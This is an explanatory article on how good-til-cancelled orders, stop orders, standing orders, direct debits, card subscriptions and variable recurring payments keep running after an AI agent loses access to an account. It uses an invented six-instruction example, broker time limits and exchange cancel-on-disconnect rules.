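# Standing orders, recurring payments and good-til-cancelled orders left by software agents

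## What is a standing instruction, and why does it outlast its sender?

A standing instruction is an order or permission that a bank, broker or merchant continues to act on without further action by whoever gave it. Most people with a bank account have several: a standing order that pays the rent, a direct debit that lets the electricity supplier collect its bills, a permission for a streaming service to charge a card every month. An investor's order to buy a share well below today's price can stay open at a broker for weeks before the price falls that far. The institution may carry out an instruction once or many times, whether or not the person who gave it is still paying attention.

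A person at a screor bank counter used to set up a private customer's standing instructions. Now software can do it. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade shares in a dedicated account and buy things with a dedicated virtual card (Robinhood, 2026). A customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, which ends its access to the account. Orders and payments the agent has already set up have to be dealt with separately, because other parties hold them by then.

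An agent, in this sense, is a software program, usually built on a language model, that can place orders or make payments for an account holder. The account holder is the person or firm whose money is at stake and for whom the agent acts. Disconnecting an agent means ending its access to an account, so that it can send no new instructions. (UK payments law uses the word "agent" differently. In *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* it means a person who acts for a payment institution in providing payment services, which has nothing to do with AI.)

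### Access, schedules and accepted instructions

Stopping the agent involves three things that behave differently: its access to the account, its own schedule of future actions, and the instructions an institution has already accepted.

At Robinhood, an agent reaches the account through a connection that offers a fixed set of tools. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include ones for placing a share order, cancelling an open order and reading the order history. They all depend on the same connection, so an agent that loses it can't place new orders or cancel those it has already placed. If the agent is to cancel its open orders, it has to do so before it is disconnected.

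The agent's schedule is everything the software is due to do later but has not yet sent to anyone. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample request to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Unless the broker offers a matching order type, it holds no order for this request. Some program has to keep checking whether the price has fallen far enough, and the buying stops if that program stops running.

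But the program may not be running where the account holder thinks it is. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees testing the company's built-in agent, the agent can create "automations" that run as often as every minute and can keep placing trades until the customer pauses or deletes them. Closing the app would not end such a schedule, but disabling the agent would, because it could then no longer submit anything.

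Accepted instructions, meaning those that a bank, broker or merchant has received and recorded, outlast their sender by design, because they are meant to execute without anyone present. The same Robinhood test terms keep the customer bound by any order that the broker received before the agent went off. TradeStation's *Good-Til-Canceled (GTC) Orders*, a US broker's help sheet, recommends the order type because an investor can place an order days, weeks or months ahead without repeating the process every morning. The institution needs only a stored record and a trigger, such as a date or a price. Some trading venues offer a setting called cancel on disconnect, which cancels a sender's live orders when the connection drops, but these instruments don't ordinarily work that way.

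Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a "payer" includes an account holder who *consents to the initiation of* a payment order, as well as one who initiates it personally. On that wording, a payment that software sets up with the account holder's consent is the account holder's own payment. So after the agent is gone, the bank still has a customer with an open account and an instruction from that customer.

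### Push payments, pull payments and trading orders

Either the payer or the payee can start a payment. *The Digital Financial Services (DFS) Ecosystem*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, defines a push payment as one where the payer instructs a provider to debit the payer's account and "push" the funds to the payee. In a pull payment, the payee starts the transfer. The standard example is the direct debit, which ACT Wiki's *Pull payment* also gives.

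Standing orders are push payments. Under the definition that the Financial Conduct Authority's *Payment Accounts Regulations* (2018) made standard for UK account providers, the provider makes regular transfers of a fixed amount to another account on the customer's instruction. Open Banking, which sets the standards for connecting outside software to UK banks, describes a scheduled transfer as a one-off payment of a specified amount to a specified payee on a specified future date.

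With a direct debit, the payer permits someone else to tell the bank to transfer money, and the amount may vary. This recorded permission is called a mandate. UK law allows the payer to give consent to the payee, the payee's payment provider or the payer's own provider, so a mandate can begin without the payer contacting their bank. An agent can create one by filling in a supplier's online sign-up form, without accessing the payer's bank account.

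Recurring card payments are also pull payments, though they involve no bank mandate. The merchant keeps the card details and starts each charge without the cardholder present. The card industry calls this a merchant-initiated transaction. PayCompass' *Push vs Pull Payments*, a payment vendor's guide, uses a subscription on a stored card as its example of a pull.

Whether a payment is push or pull affects how easily an account holder can work out what a departed agent has committed them to. With a push payment, the bank already holds the amount, date and destination, so the cost of a forgotten standing order is the amount multiplied by the number of payments. With a pull payment, the account holder's side has only the permission, and the payee supplies the figures. According to Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, only the payer can change the date or amount of a standing order, whereas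 the service provider can change those details on a direct debit.

Trading orders fit neither category, since no money moves until a trade happens and the trigger is a market price. According to the Investor.gov entry *Good-Til-Cancelled Order*, a good-til-cancelled (GTC) order is a share order that stays open until it fills or somebody cancels it, though brokers typically limit how long it can stay open. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in an older explainer that investors often use these orders to set a price far from the current one, which also makes the orders easy to forget. A conditional order becomes active only when a stated condition is met. The most common is the stop order, which sells a holding once its price has dropped to a chosen level. A conditional order can also be good-til-cancelled, since that term only describes how long an order lasts.

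| Instruction | Who stores it | Who or what triggers the next execution | What ends it without human action | Who can list it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTC order | The broker | The market, on reaching the order's price | A complete fill, or the broker's time limit | The account holder, in the broker's order list; an agent that still has access |
| Conditional order | The broker | The market, on meeting the condition | A complete fill after the trigger, or the order's expiry | The account holder, in the broker's order list; an agent that still has access |
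| Standing order | The payer's bank | The bank, on each due date | A final payment date, if the instruction has one | The account holder, at the bank; an authorised third party with consent |
| Scheduled transfer | The payer's bank | The bank, on the chosen date | Its one execution | The account holder, at the bank |
| Direct debit | The payee, and usually the payer's bank, as a mandate | The payee | Rules on unused mandates, where a scheme or bank has them | The account holder, at the bank; the payee, for its own mandates |
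| Recurring card payment | The merchant, with the card details | The merchant | The end of a fixed term, if there is one; sometimes a card that stops working | The merchant; a card statement shows only past charges |

No single party in the last column can see all six rows. The broker has no record of the subscription, and the merchant has no record of the standing order. The agent may have kept a log of everything it set up, but the log may be incomplete or wrong, and it may disappear along with the agent.

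Permission to create an instruction also doesn't always include permission to read or cancel it. Open Banking's *Standing Orders* specification lets one kind of authorised provider retrieve the standing orders on an account if the customer consents. Another kind can set one up. But in the 2019 and 2021 versions of Open Banking's *Payment Initiation Services*, the standards did not support changing or cancelling a standing order through this second kind of provider. Customers were directed to the bank's own online channel where the bank offered one. Software that used those versions could therefore set up a standing order but not cancel it, even while fully connected.

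### Six leftovers: an invented example

The following case is invented, and it serves from here on as the common example. An agent works for one account holder through March. On 31 March the account holder disconnects it. It leaves behind:

- (a) a GTC order to buy 50 shares at £80, in a company whose shares now trade at £100;
- (b) a GTC stop order that sells another holding if its price falls to £85;
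- (c) a standing order of £200 a month to the account holder's savings account;
- (d) a direct debit mandate for electricity, which the supplier has not yet used;
- (e) a 14-day free trial, begun on 25 March, that turns into a subscription at £30 a month;
- (f) a single transfer of £1,500, dated 1 June.

Suppose that the first standing order payment falls in April, that the accounts hold enough money, and that nobody does anything.

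| | April | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Buy order | Stays live; buys only if the price falls to £80 | The same, if still unfilled | The same, unless the broker's time limit ends it |
| (b) Stop order | Stays live; sells only if the price falls to £85 | The same, if not yet triggered | The same, unless the broker's time limit ends it |
| (c) Standing order | £200 to savings | £200 to savings | £200 to savings |
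| (d) Direct debit | Nothing until the supplier collects, then the amount of the bill | The amount of any bill due | The amount of any bill due |
| (e) Free trial | Free until 8 April, then £30 | £30 | £30 |
| (f) Scheduled transfer | Nothing | Nothing | £1,500 leaves on 1 June, and the instruction is spent |

Excluding electricity, £230 leaves the account holder's spending money in April, £230 in May and £1,730 in June, a total of £2,190. Of this, £600 has only moved to the account holder's own savings. The £90 for the subscription is most likely to be pure waste, if the agent needed the trial for a task in March and nobody has opened it since. The account holder can't know the electricity figure until the supplier bills, and may well owe it anyway.

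An agent that scheduled the £1,500 payment in March could check it only against the balance and plans at that time. By 1 June the standing order and the subscription have each taken two or three payments from the same balance, and the electricity supplier may have too. If there isn't enough money left, the bank may refuse the payment or let it through anyway, and the Financial Conduct Authority lists both among the account services that can carry a fee.

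The two trading orders may do nothing for three months, but they involve the most money. If (a) fills, it spends up to £4,000 before dealing costs, nearly twice the three-month total of the fixed payments. It fills only if the share has lost a fifth of its value, and a fall that large often has a good reason. The order will still buy, based on a judgement made in March, when the share price was £100. The risk with (b) is that once the price touches £85, an ordinary stop order sells for whatever the market offers, which can be well under £85 in a fast fall. But (b) may also be the holding's only protection, so cancelling everything the agent left is not obviously right.

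How long (a) and (b) last depends on the broker. TradeStation cancels a GTC order after 90 days unfilled. Under that rule, an order placed on 1 March would lapse on 30 May and one placed on 31 March would lapse on 29 June, so both of the agent's orders would be cancelled by July. In Interactive Brokers' walkthrough *Good-Til-Canceled (GTC) Orders*, the order stays in place until it fills or the user cancels it.

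On the day of the disconnection, none of the six instructions has moved any money. The trial is still free, the supplier has not billed, and the first standing order payment is days away. An account holder who checks the March bank and card statements will find none of them. The two trading orders are in the broker's list of open orders, and the subscription first appears on the card on about 8 April, eight days after the agent lost its access.

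## How does a good-til-cancelled order stay live?

Order (a) in the example, to buy 50 shares at £80 while they trade at £100, is a limit order, so the broker can pay at most £80 a share. When the agent submits it, the broker checks it, records it and sends back an acceptance. From then on the order is "working", meaning live and waiting for a match.

According to *General order types*, a help page from the large US broker Fidelity, a GTC order incurs a commission only when it executes. The order is easy to overlook because it can stay open for months without a charge that might remind the account holder of it.

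A market price of £80 doesn't guarantee a purchase either, because other buyers may be ahead in the queue at that price. Sellers might supply only 30 of the 50 shares. At the US broker Schwab, the order for the other 20 would stay open, but TradeStation would cancel it at the end of that day's session.

### Time in force

Every trading order has a time-in-force field, which sets how long the broker keeps the order valid. A day order ends at the close of trading. A GTC order carries over from one session to the next. With a good-til-date (GTD) order, the sender chooses the last day. If the agent had given order (a) an end date of 31 March, the day of the disconnection, the order would have lapsed at that day's close.

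An agent may not fill in every field of an order, so the default duration matters. Interactive Brokers' *Supported Order Types* lists "day" as the default, so a GTC order there must be requested, either by deliberate choice or by a line in somebody's code. Because cryptocurrency trades around the clock, with no daily close at which a day order could end, tastyworks' *What is Time-In-Force?* describes all working cryptocurrency orders at that broker as inherently GTC. An agent can therefore leave a lasting order there without asking for one.

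### Orders that wait for a condition

Once triggered, a stop order such as (b) becomes a market order, which trades at the next available price. A stop-limit order becomes a limit order. If (b) were a stop-limit order with a limit of £84, it would never sell for less than £84, but it might not sell at all if the price fell straight past £84.

A trailing stop order to sell has a trigger price that rises with the share price but never falls. In Fidelity's example, an investor sets a sell order to trail $1 behind a share priced at $27. The share climbs to $29, which raises the trigger to $28, and the order sells when the price falls back to $28.

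Brokers can also link orders to each other. In a one-cancels-the-other pair, such as a sell order at £120 and a stop at £85 on the same shares, the broker cancels one order when the other fills. Both can still execute in a fast market, and Fidelity has a check that helps prevent this only for retirement accounts. A bracket order attaches such a pair to an initial order. If (a) had a bracket, a purchase at £80 would activate two new sell orders, perhaps one at £96 to take a profit and one at £72 to limit a loss.

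An agent that places a bracket order can leave behind orders that aren't active yet. At Fidelity, a simple linked GTC order, in which one order triggers another, lasts 180 days in total. If the first order fills on day 30, the second stays live for up to 150 more days. An agent disconnected in March could therefore cause a sale in September of shares that the account didn't own until the summer.

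### Where the order rests

An order may wait at an exchange, on the broker's computers or in the sender's own software. Only an order in the sender's software is lost if the agent's machine shuts down.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to keep good-til-cancelled (GTC) and stop orders on its own books. *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016), a notice to trading firms, announced that NYSE would cancel all of them after the close on 26 February 2016 and accept no new ones from 29 February. Brokers could still take stop orders from their clients. NYSE had explained its reasons in a filing that the SEC published as *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015). Stop orders can worsen a fall in prices, because each one turns into a sale at whatever price is available. Removing GTC orders from the exchange made brokers responsible for monitoring their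 customers' orders, which they could previously leave at the exchange until they executed. The filing also deleted an old rule that required member firms to ask customers for GTC orders wherever possible, to save repeating the same order each morning.

Nasdaq also proposed to discontinue GTC orders in its share market almost ten years later (Federal Register, 2025). The definition that Nasdaq (2025) removed from its rules had already limited these orders to one year after entry, despite their name. Other US share exchanges may still hold GTC orders, since a technical specification from the exchange operator Cboe, *US Equities FIX Port Attributes*, contains instructions for GTC orders carried over from earlier days.

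An account holder may notice no change when an exchange stops accepting GTC orders, because a broker can store the instruction and send the exchange a new day order every morning. Brokers already store many conditional orders themselves. Fidelity keeps trailing stops in a separate file and sends nothing to the market until the condition is met. Interactive Brokers' *US Futures Order Handling Rules* describe a similar practice for US futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date), in which the broker simulates stop orders on its own books. An order in a broker's file is as independent of the agent as one at the exchange, but it depends on the broker's systems and price data working when the order is triggered.

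Two threads on the user forum of NinjaTrader, a trading program, show that the exchange or broker holds some orders, while the user's side has to manage others. In *stop orders*, uday12 asked what would happen to a stop order sent to Interactive Brokers if the power or internet connection failed. Support replied that an accepted or working order sits at the exchange, or on Interactive Brokers' servers if the exchange doesn't support that order type, whether a person or a program sent it. In *Interactive Brokers Trailing Stop Order*, kylegee asked about sending a trailing stop to the same broker. Support replied that NinjaTrader couldn't do so and that the user's side had to manage it.

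A trailing stop that the sender manages is usually an ordinary stop order that the software keeps replacing at a higher price. If the agent had been doing this with order (b), the broker would still hold a stop at £85 after the disconnection, but nothing would raise it. If the holding rose to £140 by August, the account holder might believe the stop was just below the market price when it was actually £55 below.

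Paired orders can fail in the same way. An agent might place a sell order at £120 and a stop at £85 as two separate orders, planning to cancel one when the other filled. If the agent was gone by the time the shares sold at £120, the stop would stay live even though the account no longer owned the shares. If the price later fell to £85, the broker might reject the order or, in an account that allows it, sell shares the account holder would then have to buy back. A pair that the broker itself links doesn't have this problem.

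### How long brokers keep a GTC order

"Until cancelled" usually includes cancellation by the broker. Despite the open-ended wording of its walkthrough, Interactive Brokers lists four events that generally cancel a GTC order automatically:

- a stock split, or a corporate action that exchanges or distributes shares;
- a dividend above 3% of the previous day's closing price, or any special dividend;
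- 90 days in which the customer doesn't log in;
- the end of the calendar quarter after the one in which the customer placed the order.

Under the quarter rule, how long an order lasts depends heavily on its entry date. An order placed on 31 March ends on 30 June, after 91 days, while one placed a day later ends on 30 September, after 182. The login rule may not cancel forgotten orders, because it depends on the account holder's absence rather than the agent's. An account holder who logs in now and then to look at the balance keeps the departed agent's orders alive.

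Modifying an order can also extend it. Interactive Brokers gives a modified order a new expiry date, at the end of the quarter following the change. TradeStation restarts its 90 days when a customer cancels and replaces an order. If an agent changes its limit price every week, the order will therefore reach the broker's time limit only after the agent stops making changes.

Fidelity and Schwab now let a good-til-cancelled (GTC) order stay open for up to 180 days. Their limits used to be shorter. Schwab's older guide, *Mastering the Order Types*, gives 60 days, and Fidelity's *Help Glossary* gives 120. *Order durations*, from the Canadian broker Questrade, gives a maximum of 90 days for any order. At tastyworks, a GTC order has no time limit, except that an order for options expires when the options do.

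| Broker | Time limit on a GTC share order | When an order placed on 31 March lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TradeStation | 90 days | 29 June |
| Questrade | 90 days | 29 June |
| Interactive Brokers | End of the following calendar quarter, or 90 days without a login | 30 June at the latest |
| Fidelity | 180 days, or an earlier date that the customer picks | 27 September |
| Schwab | Up to 180 days | 27 September |
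| tastyworks | None | Never |

If an order's expiry date falls on a weekend or holiday, Fidelity moves it to the next business day, while according to a Schwab tutorial, the order expires sooner if the market is closed at the end of the period.

Brokers cancel orders at a stock split because the order prices were set for the old shares. If the company in order (a) split each share into two, the price would drop from £100 to about £50 without any loss to shareholders. An order to buy at £80 or less would then fill at once, although nothing had become cheaper. A sell stop at £85 would also trigger. Interactive Brokers promises only its best efforts to cancel such orders. If it learns of a corporate action within 48 hours of the effective date, the old orders may stay live and execute. The broker makes the customer responsible for watching the account, but the customer may not know about an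 order left by an agent.

Ordinary dividends have a smaller effect, and brokers handle them in different ways. On the day a share starts trading without its dividend, it usually opens lower by about the dividend amount. Unless the customer opts out, Fidelity lowers GTC buy limits and sell stops by the amount of the dividend, so a £2 dividend would turn the £80 limit into £78. TradeStation leaves the order at £80 by default. If a sell stop isn't lowered, each dividend brings the share price a little closer to the trigger.

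### What a lost connection does

Professional trading firms connect their computers directly to exchanges, and many exchanges offer them cancel on disconnect. GTC orders are often exempt from it.

CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, can cancel a firm's resting futures and options orders when its connection fails, but this doesn't apply to good-til-cancelled (GTC) or good-til-date (GTD) orders. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains that both sides exchange short "heartbeat" messages at an interval the client chooses. If CME receives nothing for longer than that interval, it sends a test message. If it still receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the eligible orders. The setting is on by default for new connections, but an orderly logout doesn't trigger it, so an agent that logs out normally would leave even its day orders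 working until the close.

CME's cancel-on-disconnect setting does not cancel GTC or GTD orders. CME Group's *Enable/Disable Cancel on Disconnect*, the help page for administrators, rules out using the setting for these orders, and CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, which carries a 2026 copyright date, limits it to day and session orders. *CME Overview*, from the trading software vendor Trading Technologies, also exempts GTC and GTD orders. However, the table in the same vendor's *Cancel on Disconnect Support* lists an "All" option at CME that cancels them too. This is probably a copying mistake, because the entry is word for word the same as the one for the Cboe Futures Exchange (CFE), where the "All" option does exist.

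CFE's rule is stricter. Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels a firm's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message, which can be as little as ten seconds. The firm can choose whether GTC orders are included. According to Cboe's *FIX Order Entry Port Attributes*, the default is to cancel them after an orderly logout as well as a crash. If the firm later changes this setting, the change doesn't apply to GTC orders carried over from previous days unless the firm cancels and resubmits them.

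The two exchanges also differ when their own systems fail. CME used to cancel GTC orders when it switched to its backup site, but CME Group (2025) announced that from 23 November 2025 they would stay live and keep their place in the queue. According to CME Group's *Order Entry Path DR Process*, CME deletes all other open orders without sending the sender a cancellation message. CFE cancels all orders, including GTC orders, if a switch between matching systems takes longer than five minutes. CME still clears GTC orders when it changes a product's price steps. CME Group (2026) scheduled such a clearance in Nasdaq-100 options for 23 January 2026.

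Most account holders' agents never use these settings, because they send orders to a broker, which has its own connection to the exchange. If an agent loses its link to the broker, the broker's heartbeats to the exchange continue, so the exchange detects no fault. Even for a firm with a direct connection, a heartbeat proves only that the connection works. The program that sends it can keep running after the part that makes trading decisions has crashed. A dead man's switch, the timer that runs out unless it is renewed, can instead rely on the decision-making part for each renewal.

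### The odds that a forgotten order fills

How likely is order (a) to buy the shares before the broker's time limit ends it? A standard simplified model of share prices gives a rough answer. Write S for today's price, L for the limit, T for the time in years and σ for the volatility, meaning the typical size of the share's price swings over a year. Assume that the logarithm of the price wanders continuously and at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. Then the probability that the price touches L within time T is

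P = 2N(−ln(S/L) / (σ√T))

where ln is the natural logarithm and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Once the price touches £80, it is as likely to end the period below £80 as above it, so half of the paths that touch £80 finish below it. A path can't finish below £80 without touching it, so the chance of touching is twice the chance of finishing below. The normal distribution gives the chance of finishing below.

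In the example, S is 100, L is 80 and ln(100/80) is 0.223. With a volatility of 30% a year, σ√T is 0.149 over 90 days. The fraction is then 1.50, N(−1.50) is about 0.067, and the probability is about 13%. Over 180 days, σ√T rises to 0.211 and the probability to 29%. Doubling the time more than doubles the probability because a 20% fall usually takes a while.

| Volatility of the share | Touches £80 within 90 days | Within 180 days | Within a year |
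| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% a year | 2% | 11% | 26% |
| 30% a year | 13% | 29% | 46% |
| 50% a year | 37% | 53% | 66% |

At 30% volatility, the same forgotten order is more than twice as likely to fill at a broker with a 180-day limit as at one with a 90-day limit. Stop orders tend to be set closer to the market price and are triggered more often. If the holding in (b) also traded at £100 with 30% volatility, it would have about a 28% chance of falling to £85 within 90 days and a 44% chance within 180.

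If the order fills, the account spends £4,000 and, in the model, receives shares worth exactly that much. The shares are then as likely to finish the period above £80 as below it. The account holder is left with shares that nobody currently wants the account to hold, bought with money that may have been meant for something else.

Real losses come from news. Suppose the share has drifted down to £81 when the company issues a profit warning that makes it worth £70. Whoever reads the warning first can sell to anyone still bidding £80. An investor at a screen would try to cancel and might succeed. The agent's order stays in place and spends £4,000 on 50 shares that are worth £3,500 a few minutes later.

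A resting limit order in effect gives everyone else a free option, which is a right to trade at a fixed price without an obligation to do so. People normally pay for that right. Order (a) lets anyone sell 50 shares at £80, and they will be keenest to do it when the shares are worth less. If good news takes the share to £130, the order buys nothing. An attentive investor limits the losses by moving or cancelling the order as news arrives. Nobody does this for a forgotten order, and the longer it stays open, the more news its price fails to reflect.

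The limit price does cap the damage in one respect. A buy limit sets only the highest price, so if the warning came overnight and the share opened at £70, the order would probably buy at around £70. A stop order sets no minimum price, so (b) would also sell at around £70, £15 below its trigger.

The formula includes no upward drift, though shares have tended to rise over long periods. A drift of 5% a year in the log price would cut the 180-day figure from 29% to about 25%. The formula also uses a constant volatility, but actual volatility changes and often jumps when prices fall. It counts dips at any hour, but an order that works only in regular trading hours misses any dip that comes and goes overnight. The price can also touch £80 without the order filling, because other orders may be ahead of it in the queue. Splits and large dividends may end the order early. The figures show the scale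 of the risk and how quickly it grows with time, but they are too rough to predict what a particular order will do.

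## How do standing orders, direct debits and scheduled transfers keep running?

A date or a request from the payee is enough to trigger most bank payments, whereas a trading order depends on a price. Three of the six items the agent left behind are bank payments: the £200 standing order to savings (c), the electricity direct debit (d) and the £1,500 transfer dated 1 June (f).

### Standing orders and scheduled transfers

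For a standing order, the bank stores the account to debit, the destination's sort code and account number, a reference, the amount, the frequency, the next payment date and, if the customer chose one, a final date. For a scheduled transfer, it stores the same details except the frequency and final date. Neither record includes a purpose the bank could check, so if an agent scheduled £1,500 to pay a builder who never turned up, the bank would still send the money.

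On the due date, the bank checks that the account is open and has enough money or an agreed overdraft, then sends the payment. It moves a standing order's next date forward by a month, unless the final date has passed. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a bank treats a future-dated order as received on the agreed date, or on the next business day if the agreed date isn't a business day. Whether (f) goes through therefore depends on the balance on 1 June.

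UK banks generally compare the payee's name with the account when a customer sets up a payment, and after that they rely on the sort code and account number. The *FAQs* for Bacs, the system that carries UK direct debits and bulk credits such as wages, tell senders to double-check both numbers because Bacs processes payments using only those. If an agent gets a digit wrong in a standing order, and the wrong account exists, the money goes to that account every month.

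When funds are short, many UK banks try again later the same day before they refuse the payment. A refused standing order doesn't normally build up arrears: if April's £200 fails, the bank tries to send £200 in May, not £400. A refused scheduled transfer usually isn't tried again, so someone has to resend the money if it is still owed. The order in which the bank processes payments can also determine which one fails. Suppose (c) also falls due on 1 June and the account holds £1,600 with no overdraft. The balance covers either the £1,500 or the £200 standing order, but not both, so whichever the bank processes second fails.

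### One direct debit collection

The agent's part in (d) ended when it submitted the supplier's sign-up form. The supplier, Bacs and the bank carry out most of the later steps.

Bacs calls the mandate a Direct Debit Instruction. Under its electronic set-up service, AUDDIS, the supplier keeps the signed instruction and sends only the details to the payer's bank. The supplier is responsible for checking the customer's identity. Software can test whether the sort code and account number are a valid combination, but not whether the account belongs to the person named on the form. Banks generally ask for a copy of the instruction only if the customer disputes signing it, so the bank may never learn that software filled in the form. From 1 July 2027, Bacs will take no new applications for the alternative to AUDDIS.

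The supplier should send the details within ten working days of the signature, even if the first bill is months away. If the agent completed the form on 31 March, the mandate might not reach the bank until mid-April. An account holder who checked the bank's list of direct debits on the day of the disconnection could miss the mandate.

The supplier must then give advance notice before the first collection and before any change of amount, date or frequency. The default is at least ten working days plus postal time, but the supplier and the customer can agree on a different period, and the agent may have accepted one. *Bacs underlines the rules about advance notice*, a guide from the payment vendor Access PaySuite, lists the total amount and the due date among the required contents. This notice may be the account holder's only chance to see the amount before the money leaves. It goes to the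 contact address on the sign-up form, which could be a mailbox that only the agent read.

The supplier then submits a file of collections to Bacs. According to allpay's *Direct Debit User Guide*, another vendor source, a collection enters the processing cycle three working days before its date. In GoCardless' *Our customer JustGiving discusses the power of cVRPs in the charity sector* (2026), the fundraising platform JustGiving gives the example of a donor who signs up on the 12th for collection on the 15th. This is too late, so the first donation leaves the account a month later.

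On the collection date, the customer's bank matches the request to the mandate and debits the account if there is enough money. A Bacs mandate has no maximum amount, so the bank has no limit to check the bill against. If the account doesn't have enough money, or the customer has cancelled the mandate, the bank returns the collection unpaid. The customer still owes the bill, and after a return for lack of funds the supplier may try again under the same mandate.

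AI agents have also begun to appear on the collecting side. In September 2026, GoCardless (2026), which collects bank payments for businesses, announced a live checkout in which an AI agent offers donors a monthly gift of £5, £10 or £15 to the food bank charity Trussell. The donor enters their bank details in the chat, and the agent sets up a direct debit mandate that stays in place when the chat is closed.

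### When an unused mandate lapses

Bacs requires banks to keep a direct debit mandate on file for at least 24 months from receipt or from the last payment. According to a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, the minimum was 13 months until 1 January 2022. The rule is meant to stop unused mandates from staying active indefinitely. ClearBank's technical guide, *Bacs Direct Debit Instructions*, describes weekly checks that cancel mandates unused for 24 months, unless the collecting firm has arranged a longer period with its sponsoring bank.

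Banks can be slow to apply the rule. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, a credit card company last requested a payment in March 2021, and Halifax cancelled the mandate about 30 months later, on 2 October 2023. The ombudsman judged the case under the old 13-month rule and found that Halifax had done nothing wrong by cancelling. The customer thought the cancellation was unfair, so a customer can still want a mandate that has gone unused.

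SEPA, the shared system for euro payments across Europe, allows a longer gap between debits. A mandate expires automatically after 36 months without a debit, according to Novalnet's *Validity of the SEPA mandate*, a payment vendor's glossary. Each debit restarts the 36 months.

US businesses collect recurring payments over the ACH network, which carries bulk transfers between banks. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, the customer signs or electronically authenticates an authorisation and receives a copy. If the amount will change, the customer must get ten days' written notice. Regulation E does not set a time after which an unused authorisation lapses.

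| | UK direct debit (Bacs) | SEPA direct debit | US preauthorised ACH debit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the mandate | The payee; the payer's bank keeps the details | The payee | The payee; the customer has a copy |
| Can the amount change? | Yes, with advance notice | Yes, with advance notice | Yes, with written notice |
| When it lapses if unused | After at least 24 months | After 36 months | No period in Regulation E |

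If the electricity supplier never bills, (d) could lapse about two years after the bank received it. A single collection would restart the period, so these rules remove only mandates that are taking no money, and a forgotten £10 monthly donation would continue. In the GoCardless article, JustGiving puts the average life of a repeat donation at around 38 months by direct debit and 14 months by card, and some of its direct debits have run for 21 years. It attributes the difference to the fact that cards expire, unlike bank accounts. The averages don't distinguish donors who still care about the charity from those who have forgotten it.

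### Fixed and variable amounts

Over a year, (c) moves £2,400. The cost of (d) is harder to predict. Suppose the supplier charges £80 a month for three months and then raises it to £140. The year costs £1,500 instead of £960, and the bank pays all twelve collections under the permission the agent gave in March. The supplier has to send notice of the increase but doesn't need a reply.

Bacs also allows "amalgamation", in which a firm collects payments for more than one contract under a single mandate. If the agent had signed up for the supplier's boiler cover, the existing mandate could pay for that as well.

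A direct debit is less likely than a standing order to keep paying for a service that has ended. The payee has to request each collection, and an honest supplier stops when the customer closes the account. A standing order for rent continues after the tenant has moved out, because the bank doesn't know about the move and the landlord doesn't have to ask for the money. UK direct debits also have stronger refund rights than standing orders.

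### Variable recurring payments

UK banks now support a payment permission that limits the amount in advance. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the current standard, defines variable recurring payments (VRPs) as a series of payments that a payment initiation provider starts under a long-held consent. The provider is a regulated company that sends payment orders to the customer's bank. The customer approves the consent once at the bank and does not have to approve later payments.

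Under that standard, a VRP consent names a fixed payee and contains a maximum per payment, a maximum per period (from a day to a year) and an expiry setting. The bank must display these limits before the customer approves them, and must reject any payment outside them. So, unlike with a direct debit form, an agent can't complete a VRP consent unless the account holder approves it or the agent can pass the bank's security check.

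Suppose (d) were a VRP with a limit of £150 per payment and £150 per calendar month, starting on 1 April and ending on 31 March. The supplier's increase to £140 would go through, but the bank would reject a payment of £160. The supplier could collect at most £1,800 in the year (12 × £150). If a consent starts partway through a calendar period, the first limit shrinks in proportion. *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a developer guide from the payment company Modulr, gives the example of a £1,000 monthly limit that a customer authorises halfway through the month, which leaves £500 for the rest of that month.

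Each consent has its own ceiling. According to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, a customer can give any number of consents to pay the same payee, and the bank treats each separately. An agent that set up the £150 consent twice by mistake would raise the combined monthly ceiling to £300.

The end date is optional, and under the standard, leaving it blank makes the consent indefinite. Modulr requires both limits on the amount, but if the end date is blank, it uses the value that the bank provides. Open Banking Limited specifies that a consent stays active after 13 months without a payment, and that a bank shouldn't withdraw the provider's access merely because of inactivity. The provider is responsible for managing dormant consents. A VRP can therefore outlast an unused direct debit mandate, though with a limit on what it can take in any month.

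Unlike a standing order, a variable recurring payment (VRP) consent makes no payments by itself. The provider has to send each one as an immediate payment. If only the agent was prompting the provider, the payments stop when the agent does, though the consent remains. They continue if the supplier's billing system prompts the provider.

At first, banks had to offer VRPs only for "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts. An order from the Competition and Markets Authority requires the UK's nine largest current account providers to support sweeping, but it doesn't cover online purchases or sweeping into investments. Commercial VRPs, which pay other people and firms, started on a larger scale on 2 June 2026, when UK Payments Initiative launched a shared scheme. The company is owned by banks and payment firms including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Monzo. Its press release,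 carried in The Green Sheet's *UK banks, fintechs join forces to launch new payment scheme* (2026), lists government, utilities, charities and financial services as the initial uses. Scottish Financial News' *Major banks line up behind recurring payments alternative to Visa and Mastercard* lists early adopters including the investment platforms Trading 212 and IG Group and a Scottish housing association.

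At the launch, extending commercial VRPs to subscriptions and general online shopping was still an ambition for later. Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK’s cVRP moment* (2026) had warned in May that e-commerce was further off than many hoped. Under the initial scope, the electricity bill in (d) could be paid by commercial VRP, while the £30 subscription in (e) would stay on the card.

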